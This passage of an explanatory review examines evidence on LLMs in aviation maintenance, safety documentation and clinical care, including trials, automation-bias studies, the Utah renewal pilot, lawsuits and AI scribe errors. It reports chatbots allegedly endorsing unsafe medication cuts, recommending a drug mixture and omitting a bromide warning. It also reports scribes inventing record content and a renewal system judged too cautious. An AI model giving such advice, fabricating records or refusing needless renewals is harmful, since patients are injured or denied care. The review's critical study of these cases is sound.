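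Accuracy also varied by aircraft. Qwen3-235B-Instruct correctly answered 82 percent of the questions about the Airbus A320's mechanical systems, but no model reached 60 percent on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. A likely reason is that far more has been written about the A320. An airline that tested an assistant only on questions about the A320 could easily overestimate how well it would work for a rarer aircraft.

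GPT-4o marked the open questions. Zhang and colleagues report that people marked the answers about likely causes, but their appendix includes a prompt for GPT-4o to mark them, so it isn't clear how much qualified mechanics contributed. Their judgement matters because a fault can have several plausible causes, and the reference answer comes from what happened in one case. A mechanic might accept an answer that differs from the reference, or reject one that names the right part but suggests doing the checks in a dangerous order.

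Analysts might also want help with incident reports, such as those in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Iyengar and colleagues cite earlier work on sorting such reports by type of event. A useful test would compare a model's labels with those assigned independently by experienced analysts, and would count missed hazards separately from harmless disagreements over categories.

### Whether grounding reduced errors

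Developers often try to reduce hallucination by grounding an LLM's answers in retrieved documents or database records. In *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026), Immordino, Vaiuso and Righi of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences tested this approach on European safety rules for drones. Their assistant searches the rules and must base its answer on the passages it finds.

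When questions used the same wording as the rules, the search ranked the right passage first every time, but only half of the answers were fully supported by the text and citations. The published categories don't explain the other half, none of which were classed as unsupported or incomplete. When the researchers reworded the questions more heavily, the right passage was missing from the top ten search results in a quarter of cases.

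The sample was very small. Immordino and colleagues describe 15 questions, five for each style of wording, but all the percentages for each style are multiples of 25, which would fit four questions per style, not five. A single different answer would have changed the results considerably.

The assistant also classified five example drone operations. The team ran it ten times on each operation and compared the most common answer with labels prepared by the team. The assistant chose the right regulatory pathway 66.6 percent of the time, but a score based on five operations should be a multiple of 20 percent, so the counts behind this figure are also unclear. Taking the most common of ten answers removes occasional errors, but not a misunderstanding that recurs in most runs.

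Iyengar and colleagues, whose system answers questions from a graph of accident records, report better accuracy than an LLM alone but give no error rates to support this. The system failed in their own example, in which a user asked for two accidents involving Boeing aircraft at Los Angeles airport. The database query selected for both conditions and found two records, but it did not return the manufacturer or the airport code. The model that wrote the answer did not have the information to confirm that the records met the conditions, so the user got the reply that the question could not be answered.

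This error is safer than inventing an accident, but a safety analyst might conclude that the database had nothing relevant. Neither study counted the same model's errors with and without grounding, so they do not show how much grounding helped. They show that the search, the query and the written answer can each fail separately. In a fair comparison, both versions would answer the same questions, and experts would count false statements, omissions and unnecessary refusals.

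### Writing and reviewing safety documents

LLMs may also help produce the evidence that manufacturers give regulators. *Evaluation of an AI-aided Document Framework for Certification* (Stoppa, Katabathula and Frank, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, describes a database that would bring together rules and standards for new kinds of aircraft engines. It links related passages and labels each entry, for instance as a requirement or as guidance. The team was still adding documents and trying out random human checks of the entries, and had not yet tested a language model on certification work.

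*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with language models on assurance cases. An assurance case is a document that breaks a claim such as "this pump is safe" into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The one for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers with this much to read may check the presentation more carefully than the argument.

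Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash assurance cases from health care, the car industry and computing, along with formal rules for reviewing them. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models found some real weaknesses, but they also reported problems that did not exist and made comments too general to help an author. The team concludes that human reviewers are still necessary.

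They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. A review could score well on all three and still miss a flaw that makes a device dangerous. A stronger test would plant serious flaws in otherwise sound assurance cases, then measure how many the model finds and how many nonexistent flaws it reports.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on using LLMs for safety analysis. Of these, 26 only discussed ideas, and few dealt directly with medical devices. In experiments that relied mainly on prompts, LLMs often produced useful lists of hazards quickly, but the lists tended to omit rare hazards, repeat common ones and include weak safeguards. Many experiments used public examples, which might have been in the models' training data.

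The team proposes, but has not yet tested, a system for medical devices in which every suggested hazard comes with its source, its assumptions and a record of expert review. This information would help an engineer reject a hazard or risk score that has no evidence behind it. It would help less with omissions, because a hazard the model never suggested would have no entry.

### From a hazard analysis into an approved product

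Suppose a company uses an LLM to draft the hazard list for an infusion pump, which delivers medicine through a tube. The model lists wrong doses, flat batteries and blocked tubes. It omits that the alarm for a blocked tube may come late at very low flow rates, because pressure builds slowly behind the blockage. A premature baby who depends on a steady trickle of heart medicine could go without it for a long time.

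The engineers review the draft, find it sensible and write requirements for each hazard. One requires the pump to detect a blocked tube within five minutes. They test this at a typical adult flow rate, and the pump passes. The assurance case then correctly states that the tests cover every listed hazard, and the regulator receives documents that are consistent with one another.

Each later step relies on the first list, so checking the documents for consistency won't reveal the gap. The regulator's specialists might notice it if they know about low flow rates. Complaints about similar pumps or a trial with nurses in a newborn unit could also reveal it. Another good check is for an experienced engineer to write a separate hazard list before seeing the model's draft, since people who start from a plausible list may mostly edit what is there.

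A wrong severity grade can spread in a similar way. If an LLM helps an aircraft manufacturer grade a major failure as minor, the software would need level D instead of level C, and the developer would have less than half as many DO-178C objectives to meet. Everyone could follow the level D process perfectly and still deliver software that nobody had checked rigorously enough. Regulators have rules on when a software tool needs qualification, but an engineer who treats the model's answer as a suggestion may not think of the model as a tool.

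### A superseded maintenance instruction

Suppose an airline's mechanics use an assistant to find the cause of a fault. Under revision 12 of a maintenance procedure, the mechanic replaces a valve in the cabin air system and then runs a test. After finding cracks on several aircraft, the manufacturer issues revision 13, which adds an inspection of the duct next to the valve. The airline adds revision 13 to the assistant's document collection but forgets to remove revision 12.

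A mechanic types "cabin air valve stuck, what next?" The search ranks revision 12 higher because its wording is closer to the question. The assistant summarises revision 12 accurately and cites it but doesn't mention the inspection, and the aircraft has a small crack in the duct.

| Check | Does it catch the error? |
|---|---|
| Compare each sentence with the cited passage | No. The answer matches revision 12 exactly. |
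| Ask the assistant the same question ten times | Probably not. The search is likely to return the same passage each time. |
| Have a second model review the answer | No, if it sees only the same passage. |
| Run a test set written before revision 13 | No. It would mark the outdated answer as correct. |
| Compare the cited revision with the airline's list of current documents | Yes, if the list is up to date and the document has the right label. |
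| Have the mechanic follow the current approved manual | Yes, if they read the whole procedure and not just the step that the assistant mentioned. |
| Have a second person inspect the work | Only if that person uses the current manual. |
| Test the cabin air system after the repair | Probably not. The new valve works, and a small crack may not affect the test. |

The airline should therefore have ordinary software remove superseded revisions before the search, instead of relying on the model to filter them out by date. It also has to update the test set along with the manuals. If manufacturers change 2 percent of procedures a month, about 57 answers in a set of 500 will be out of date after six months.

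Software that always chose the newest document could still give a mechanic the wrong procedure. Revision 13 might apply only to aircraft with a redesigned valve, while an older aircraft in the same fleet still needs a different procedure. The software therefore needs a record of the parts installed on each aircraft, and that record can be wrong. If someone scanned an old printout of revision 12 and uploaded it today, a filter that relied on upload dates would treat it as the newest instruction.

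## Trials with clinicians and patients

A model's test score does not show how well people will do when they use it. To find out, researchers give some people the model and compare their results with those of people without it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to these groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be similar.

Some of these trials are laboratory experiments with written cases. The researchers know the right answers and can plant errors without hurting anyone, but the participants have no sick patient in front of them. Other trials take place in working clinics, where the patients are real but serious harm is usually too rare to measure.

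### The public and written scenarios

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked, such as a search engine.

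When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 percent, on average. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent, which was no better than the control group on either measure.

Participants often gave the model incomplete information, and when it did mention a relevant condition, they didn't always include it in their answer. These problems may help explain the gap. Someone with real chest pain knows more about it than a volunteer reading a description, but may also be too frightened to describe it well. The models tested are now old, and newer ones are better at asking questions, so the size of the gap may have changed, but only another trial with people could measure the difference.

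The way a chatbot structures a conversation can affect how well it prepares patients for a medical appointment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 5,960 US adults to one of three chatbots in the Google Health App. One had minimal instructions, and the other two led users through planned steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe, and the people who had them more often felt prepared. Because every group used a chatbot, the study can't show whether any of the three was better than writing a list of questions by hand.

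### Doctors and written cases

The best-known early trial with doctors found almost no benefit from access to an LLM. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use an LLM as well as their usual resources. Graders scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against each, and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent with the LLM and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

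The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors working without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results "sobering for proponents of human–AI collaboration". They don't show that, in a clinic, the model would do better without doctors, because a doctor had already examined the patient and chosen what to write down. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) similarly criticizes the whole field for testing models mostly on patients whom researchers selected.

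A more recent experiment found a clear improvement. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a retrieval-based system that cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer.

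The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent when they reviewed the questions again with CORA. Of 736 answers, they corrected 110 wrong ones and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Only one doctor did worse overall. No comparison group reviewed the questions again without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again, though that seems unlikely to account for most of it.

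Results also depend on how people receive the advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised test of a system that makes suggestions during a spoken consultation, while the doctor is still gathering information. Its review of earlier work suggests that LLMs may help more when doctors are trained in AI or when the software is built into a shared way of working. It also mentions a sign of overreliance, which other researchers have studied by deliberately giving doctors bad advice.

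### Deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

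| Advice available | Average reasoning score | Top diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Planted errors in three of six cases | 73.3% | 76.1% |

The averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, doctors with the flawed advice got the top diagnosis right about 62 percent of the time in the three cases with errors. Using the advice was optional, and about 70 percent of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had AI advice available, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

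Warnings can help doctors who use LLMs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again planted serious errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The traffic light only helps when the other models detect the error.

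Citations can make bad advice more convincing. In 48 decisions in the CORA experiment, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. Developers often present citations as a safeguard, but the citations here may have helped persuade doctors to abandon correct answers.

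### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients. Its AI Consult tool reads their notes as they type and displays advice, including red alerts for problems it classes as serious. The 2025 version used GPT-4o.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom and colleagues (2025), working with OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Doctors judged the errors from the written records, which the tool could also affect. If it prompts a clinician to record a symptom they would otherwise have left out, the diagnosis may look better supported even though the patient gets the same treatment.

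*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

| Result | With AI Consult | Without it |
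|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The tool did not significantly reduce treatment failures. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. One clinic had 24 patients in the control group and 329 in the AI group, while another had 585 in the control group and 90 in the AI group.

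Nearly everyone recovered without a treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. If a tool reduced the failure rate from 2 to 1.6 percent, a trial would need about 35,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the reduction, and more if patients of the same clinician have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial measuring effects on hospital admissions and deaths might need over 100,000 patients.

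The quality of care seemed to improve. Experts reviewed 2,000 records and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Spending on antibiotics was also about 15 cents lower per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents. However, the tool made no clear difference to how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or started treatment for high blood pressure.

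Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in this trial but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harm. An independent review linked none of the deaths or admissions to the AI. Even with no such case among 4,693 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,600. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a wrong suggestion could do the most harm.

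*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study, set in two Nigerian clinics, that relied less on written records. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading an LLM's feedback. Doctors on site examined the same patients and assessed both plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions, so they could check a convincing note about malaria against the patient's blood test.

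### Note-taking tools and therapy chatbots

Trials of note-taking tools have mostly measured their effect on doctors. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10 percent compared with the control group, while the other made no clear difference. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, reports that both scribes improved some measures of burnout but produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

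The trial did not test whether less exhausted doctors take better care of patients, though they may. It also couldn't show how many wrong notes led to wrong treatment, because an incorrect medicine list might cause harm only months later, in another hospital.

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that AI drafts generated from electronic records reduced safety risks after discharge, while summaries written by rushed doctors were often incomplete. According to *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Xi, 2026), patients who received a plain-language AI summary before seeing a neurosurgeon reported better communication.

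The strongest favourable result on patients' health comes from a trial of a therapy chatbot. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) studied 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks while the others were on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users who had them, and anxiety symptoms by 31 percent. Both fell substantially more than in the waiting group.

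The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, not with a therapist or a simpler app. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can make any treatment look better by comparison. Therabot's developers had trained it on conversations written for therapy, and staff monitored the messages and could step in. An ordinary chatbot without that training or supervision might do much worse, especially with someone who is suicidal.

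### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's trial of Doctronic's renewal system covers 191 common medicines, including birth control and some psychiatric drugs, but no controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the results of the first five months, when a doctor still had to authorise every renewal.

The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first doctor asked for more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of cases. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases in which it did not recommend renewal.

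The 97 percent figure is slightly inflated. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the extra review could only raise the rate of agreement. All the reviewers were Doctronic physicians, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That is reassuring, but a doctor was checking every renewal at that stage. The office also said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. The trial has no randomised control group.

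In phase two, the company will check a 10 percent sample. Suppose the system handles 10,000 requests and recommends 7,200 renewals, and two doctors would reject 3 percent of these, or 216. A random 10 percent sample would include about 22 of them, and nobody would review the other 194 or so. The company can use the sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong, but not to protect most of the patients affected. Many of the 216 renewals might cause no harm, since a doctor may only have wanted a recent blood pressure reading.

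The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after the state and Doctronic had made it. According to Fierce Healthcare, the board called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) defended the state's vetting and monitoring, and the two sides later formed a working group. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

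### Which trials measured patients' health

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains why so few trials measure patients' health. Researchers can easily attribute a better diagnosis score to an LLM, but a death rate also depends on many other things. The table lists the main measure in each study.

| Study | Comparison | Main measure | Patients' health? |
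|---|---|---|---|
| UK public with written scenarios | Any other source | Conditions and actions chosen | No |
| US doctors with written cases | Usual resources | Diagnostic reasoning | No |
| Dermatologists using CORA | Their own first answers | Correct answers | No |
| Doctors in Pakistan | AI advice without planted errors | Diagnostic reasoning | No |
| Preparing for an appointment | A plain chatbot | Quality of conversation, feeling prepared | No |
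| Penda's 2025 study | Clinicians without the tool | Errors in records | No |
| Penda's randomised trial | Clinicians without the tool | Treatment failure within 14 days | Yes |
| Two AI scribes | Usual note-writing | Time on notes | No |
| Therabot | Waiting list | Symptoms | Yes |
| Utah renewals | None | Agreement with doctors | Only through reported incidents |

Trials of AI can measure an effect on deaths if they are large enough and the task is suitable. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a trial of a predictive system, not an LLM, that analysed heart tracings from 15,965 hospital patients and warned doctors about those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the AI group died, compared with 4.3 percent in the control group, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The patients were ill enough for deaths to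 be fairly common, and the warning gave doctors a clear reason to act.

### Does a human check make an unvalidated model safe?

Companies often answer doubts about a model by pointing out that a professional reviews its output. How much this helps depends on the share of errors reviewers catch. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 outputs contain a serious error. Ten of those errors remain if reviewers catch 90 percent of them, and 50 remain if reviewers catch half.

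A company that has not validated its model doesn't know whether the error rate is 1 percent or 5 percent. At 5 percent, reviewers who catch 90 percent of the errors would still miss 50 in every 10,000 outputs. To know how safe the model and its reviewers are together, someone has to measure both the model's error rate and the share of its errors that the reviewers catch.

The next table applies measured rates to the same 100 errors. The studies tested different tasks, so the results show only how widely human checking can vary.

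| Who was checking | Wrong or harmful advice resisted | Errors left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, no source seemed to support the advice | 92% | 8 |
| Dermatologists, all wrong advice | 64.6% | 35 |
| Very experienced mammogram readers | 45.5% | 55 |
| Clinicians in Kenya | 41% | 59 |
| Dermatologists, a source seemed to support the advice | 34.8% | 65 |
| Inexperienced mammogram readers | 19.8% | 80 |

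The figures for dermatologists may be too optimistic for ordinary work because they include only doctors who had written down the right answer before they saw the wrong one. A doctor who starts from an AI draft has not already committed to an answer.

The mammogram figures in *Augmentation or erosion?* come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. The system was simulated and was not an LLM. Even without a wrong suggestion, the radiologists rated only about 80 percent of the images correctly, so some of their mistakes weren't due to automation bias.

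In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu and colleagues reviewed 1,469 records of real visits in Kenya from July to September 2024, when Penda was using an earlier version of AI Consult. They found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent of visits. According to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, clinicians fully or partly adopted the advice in 59 percent of those cases, though some who adopted only part of it may have taken just the harmless part.

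At those rates, 10,000 visits would include 780 with harmful advice, and clinicians would adopt at least part of it in about 460. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result. But clinicians had adopted harmful advice in fewer than 70 visits, so the true rate of harm in such visits could be over 4 percent, or about 20 patients in every 10,000 of all visits.

Human reviewers also reject good advice. In Penda's later trial, experts examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and considered only 42 at all unsafe or inappropriate. Yet they judged the clinicians' decisions on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases, at least 674 of which involved advice the experts had not rated as unsafe or inappropriate. A hospital that measures only how often staff override the AI could mistake unjustified overrides for careful supervision.

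How well people can check a draft depends on the information they have. A doctor who has just spoken to a patient can easily notice that the draft note lists the wrong knee, but one who signs a discharge summary for a patient they barely know has much less information to check it against. The errors that remain after a review are also likely to be the hardest to notice, so the next reader will probably miss many of them too.

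A human check is still worth having. If a better model makes 10 serious errors in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers relax so much that they catch only half, 5 errors remain, compared with 10 for the worse model with excellent reviewers. But a hospital can't count on reviewers staying as good as they were during a trial. Agweyu and colleagues warn that relying on automated reasoning for a long time could erode clinicians' skills.

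Human review does not always make an unvalidated model safe. It may do so for a particular tool and team, but confirming that requires testing them together, on realistic errors and with a normal workload.

### The cost of withholding a useful tool

Patients also suffer when a useful tool arrives late. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Agweyu and colleagues cite research showing that in low- and middle-income countries, 60 percent of people who die from treatable conditions had already reached the health system. For many of these patients, the alternative to an imperfect AI tool is a clinician with no senior colleague to ask.

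Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," said Njeri, who credited AI Consult. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but a delayed diagnosis would have harmed this child. Korom and colleagues estimated that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000 at Penda alone.

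The randomised trial gives a more cautious estimate of five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. If a health service treats 100,000 similar patients a year, a one-year delay might lead to 500 extra treatment failures, but it could also lead to 1,300 or prevent 100.

In Utah, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30 percent of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. If the same share applied to deaths, that difficulty would account for about 37,500 a year. But his examples include people who can't afford the medicine, and a faster renewal won't help them pay for it.

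The argument for deploying a tool quickly is strongest when the tool adds a check to poor care and the clinician can ignore it, as at Penda. The argument is weaker when the tool replaces a check, as it will in later phases of the Utah trial. A quick renewal may take the place of an appointment the patient needed.

Researchers can test a tool while giving some people access to it. Penda enrolled its patients in less than three months, and about half of them saw a clinician who had the AI. Utah could offer automated renewal to a randomly chosen half of eligible patients, then compare how many days each group went without medicine and how many people in each were hospitalized.

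## Incident reports and what they miss

Harm too rare to show up in a trial can still come to light through individual cases. A doctor may publish a case, a family may sue, or a patient may find a drug in their record that they never took. A single good report can prove that a kind of harm is possible, but many reports leave it unclear how much the language model contributed.

### Bromide poisoning after a question about salt

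*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and he spent three weeks in hospital. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range.

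As he recovered, he said he had wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of table salt (sodium chloride) for three months.

The blood test leaves little doubt that the patient was poisoned, but the evidence about the chatbot is weaker. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they thought the swap of chloride for bromide he had read about was probably meant for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

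This makes the man's account plausible and suggests that the model left out a warning rather than telling him to eat bromide. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) says the New York Post sensationalised the case with a headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice". The man had studied nutrition at college and designed the experiment himself.

### Injuries and deaths described in lawsuits

Lawsuits often quote users' conversations with chatbots but give only one side's account. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* that Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT in 2025. In an exchange that seems to have been about an antidepressant, she asked about cutting up her pills without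 telling her doctor, and ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that."

According to the complaint, Wan later reduced her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, from 400 milligrams a day to zero. Doctors called this unsafe because it could trigger seizures, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested the claim that the reduction contributed to her death. Wan had started having seizures almost daily in about 2021, while she was still taking medication, and frequent seizures raise the risk of sudden death. The quoted messages are strong evidence of bad advice, but they can't establish the cause of her death.

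Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, survived a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), he alleges in a lawsuit that GPT-4o advised him to stay at home and limit his movement when he had dizzy spells. He also alleges that the chatbot described tenderness in his groin as probably not dangerous, and that he was in hospital the next day. The suit cites doctors who thought his lack of movement had probably caused the embolism. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that blaming chatbots for the whole outcome "oversimplifies a much bigger challenge".

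The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they allege ChatGPT "actively recommended" a mixture of Xanax and kratom on the day of the overdose and suggested that he could add Benadryl. The alleged error here is a direct recommendation, whereas in the bromide case it was probably a missing warning.

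A chatbot's part in mental illness is even harder to establish. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You’re Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who became delusional while using a chatbot. They say it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illness or existing illness getting worse. Someone who is becoming ill may also talk to a chatbot more, so heavy use could be an early symptom as well as a cause.

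### Invented passages in medical notes

The best measurement of invented passages comes from a study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which writes its transcript token by token much as an LLM does. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) summarises the 2024 study, in which Koenecke and colleagues ran more than 13,000 clips through the model. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of those, 38 percent, or about 50 clips, contained harmful inventions, such as descriptions of violence.

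The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They were not medical consultations. But *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text in recordings with long pauses, and consultations also go quiet when a doctor listens to a patient's chest. The paper describes another experiment in which a later version of Whisper produced text for 40.3 percent of recordings that contained no speech.

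Reports from real consultations are now appearing too. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes cases that Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient heard that they had the damage.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name.
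- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine.
- A note recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Healthwatch began the research for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) because patients had complained to its local branches. The cases therefore come from people who read their records and noticed a mistake. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) is about another patient who found an error this way, in a letter describing drug use that she said had never happened.

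These accounts show that the records were wrong, but apart from the distress of a false diagnosis, they mostly describe near misses, in which someone found the error before it led to the wrong treatment. They also don't show which part of the software failed. The speech recognition may have missed the word "null", or the LLM may have dropped it while writing the note. To find out, an investigator would need the recording and the transcript as well as the note.

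In a simulated consultation, the tester knows exactly what everyone said. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests of AI scribes on two simulated conversations. The provincial government had recommended the scribes, yet they regularly produced incorrect, incomplete or invented information. Two conversations are enough to question how the government chose the scribes, but not to show how often errors occur in ordinary clinics.

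### ECRI's hazard list

ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, put misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of sudden loss of access to electronic records. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* says the organisation draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests of devices.

ECRI picks the hazards it considers most urgent, which are not necessarily those that cause the most frequent or severe incidents, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking is therefore not a count of injuries. ECRI tested only general chatbots, not products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health.

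In ECRI's most specific example, its staff tested a chatbot by asking whether they could place the return electrode for electrosurgery, which carries current safely out of the body, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said yes, which could have led to burns. Nobody followed the advice, so the example shows that the chatbot gave a dangerous answer but doesn't document an injury.

### What the lack of aviation accidents shows

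By early December 2026, no widely reported aircraft accident had an LLM among its known causes. This is weak evidence that the models are safe, because few flights depend on them and many of the cockpit products Siff describes are still in development. Even if crews had used an LLM assistant on 10,000 flights without a fatal accident, the true fatal accident rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,300 flights, which no airline would tolerate.

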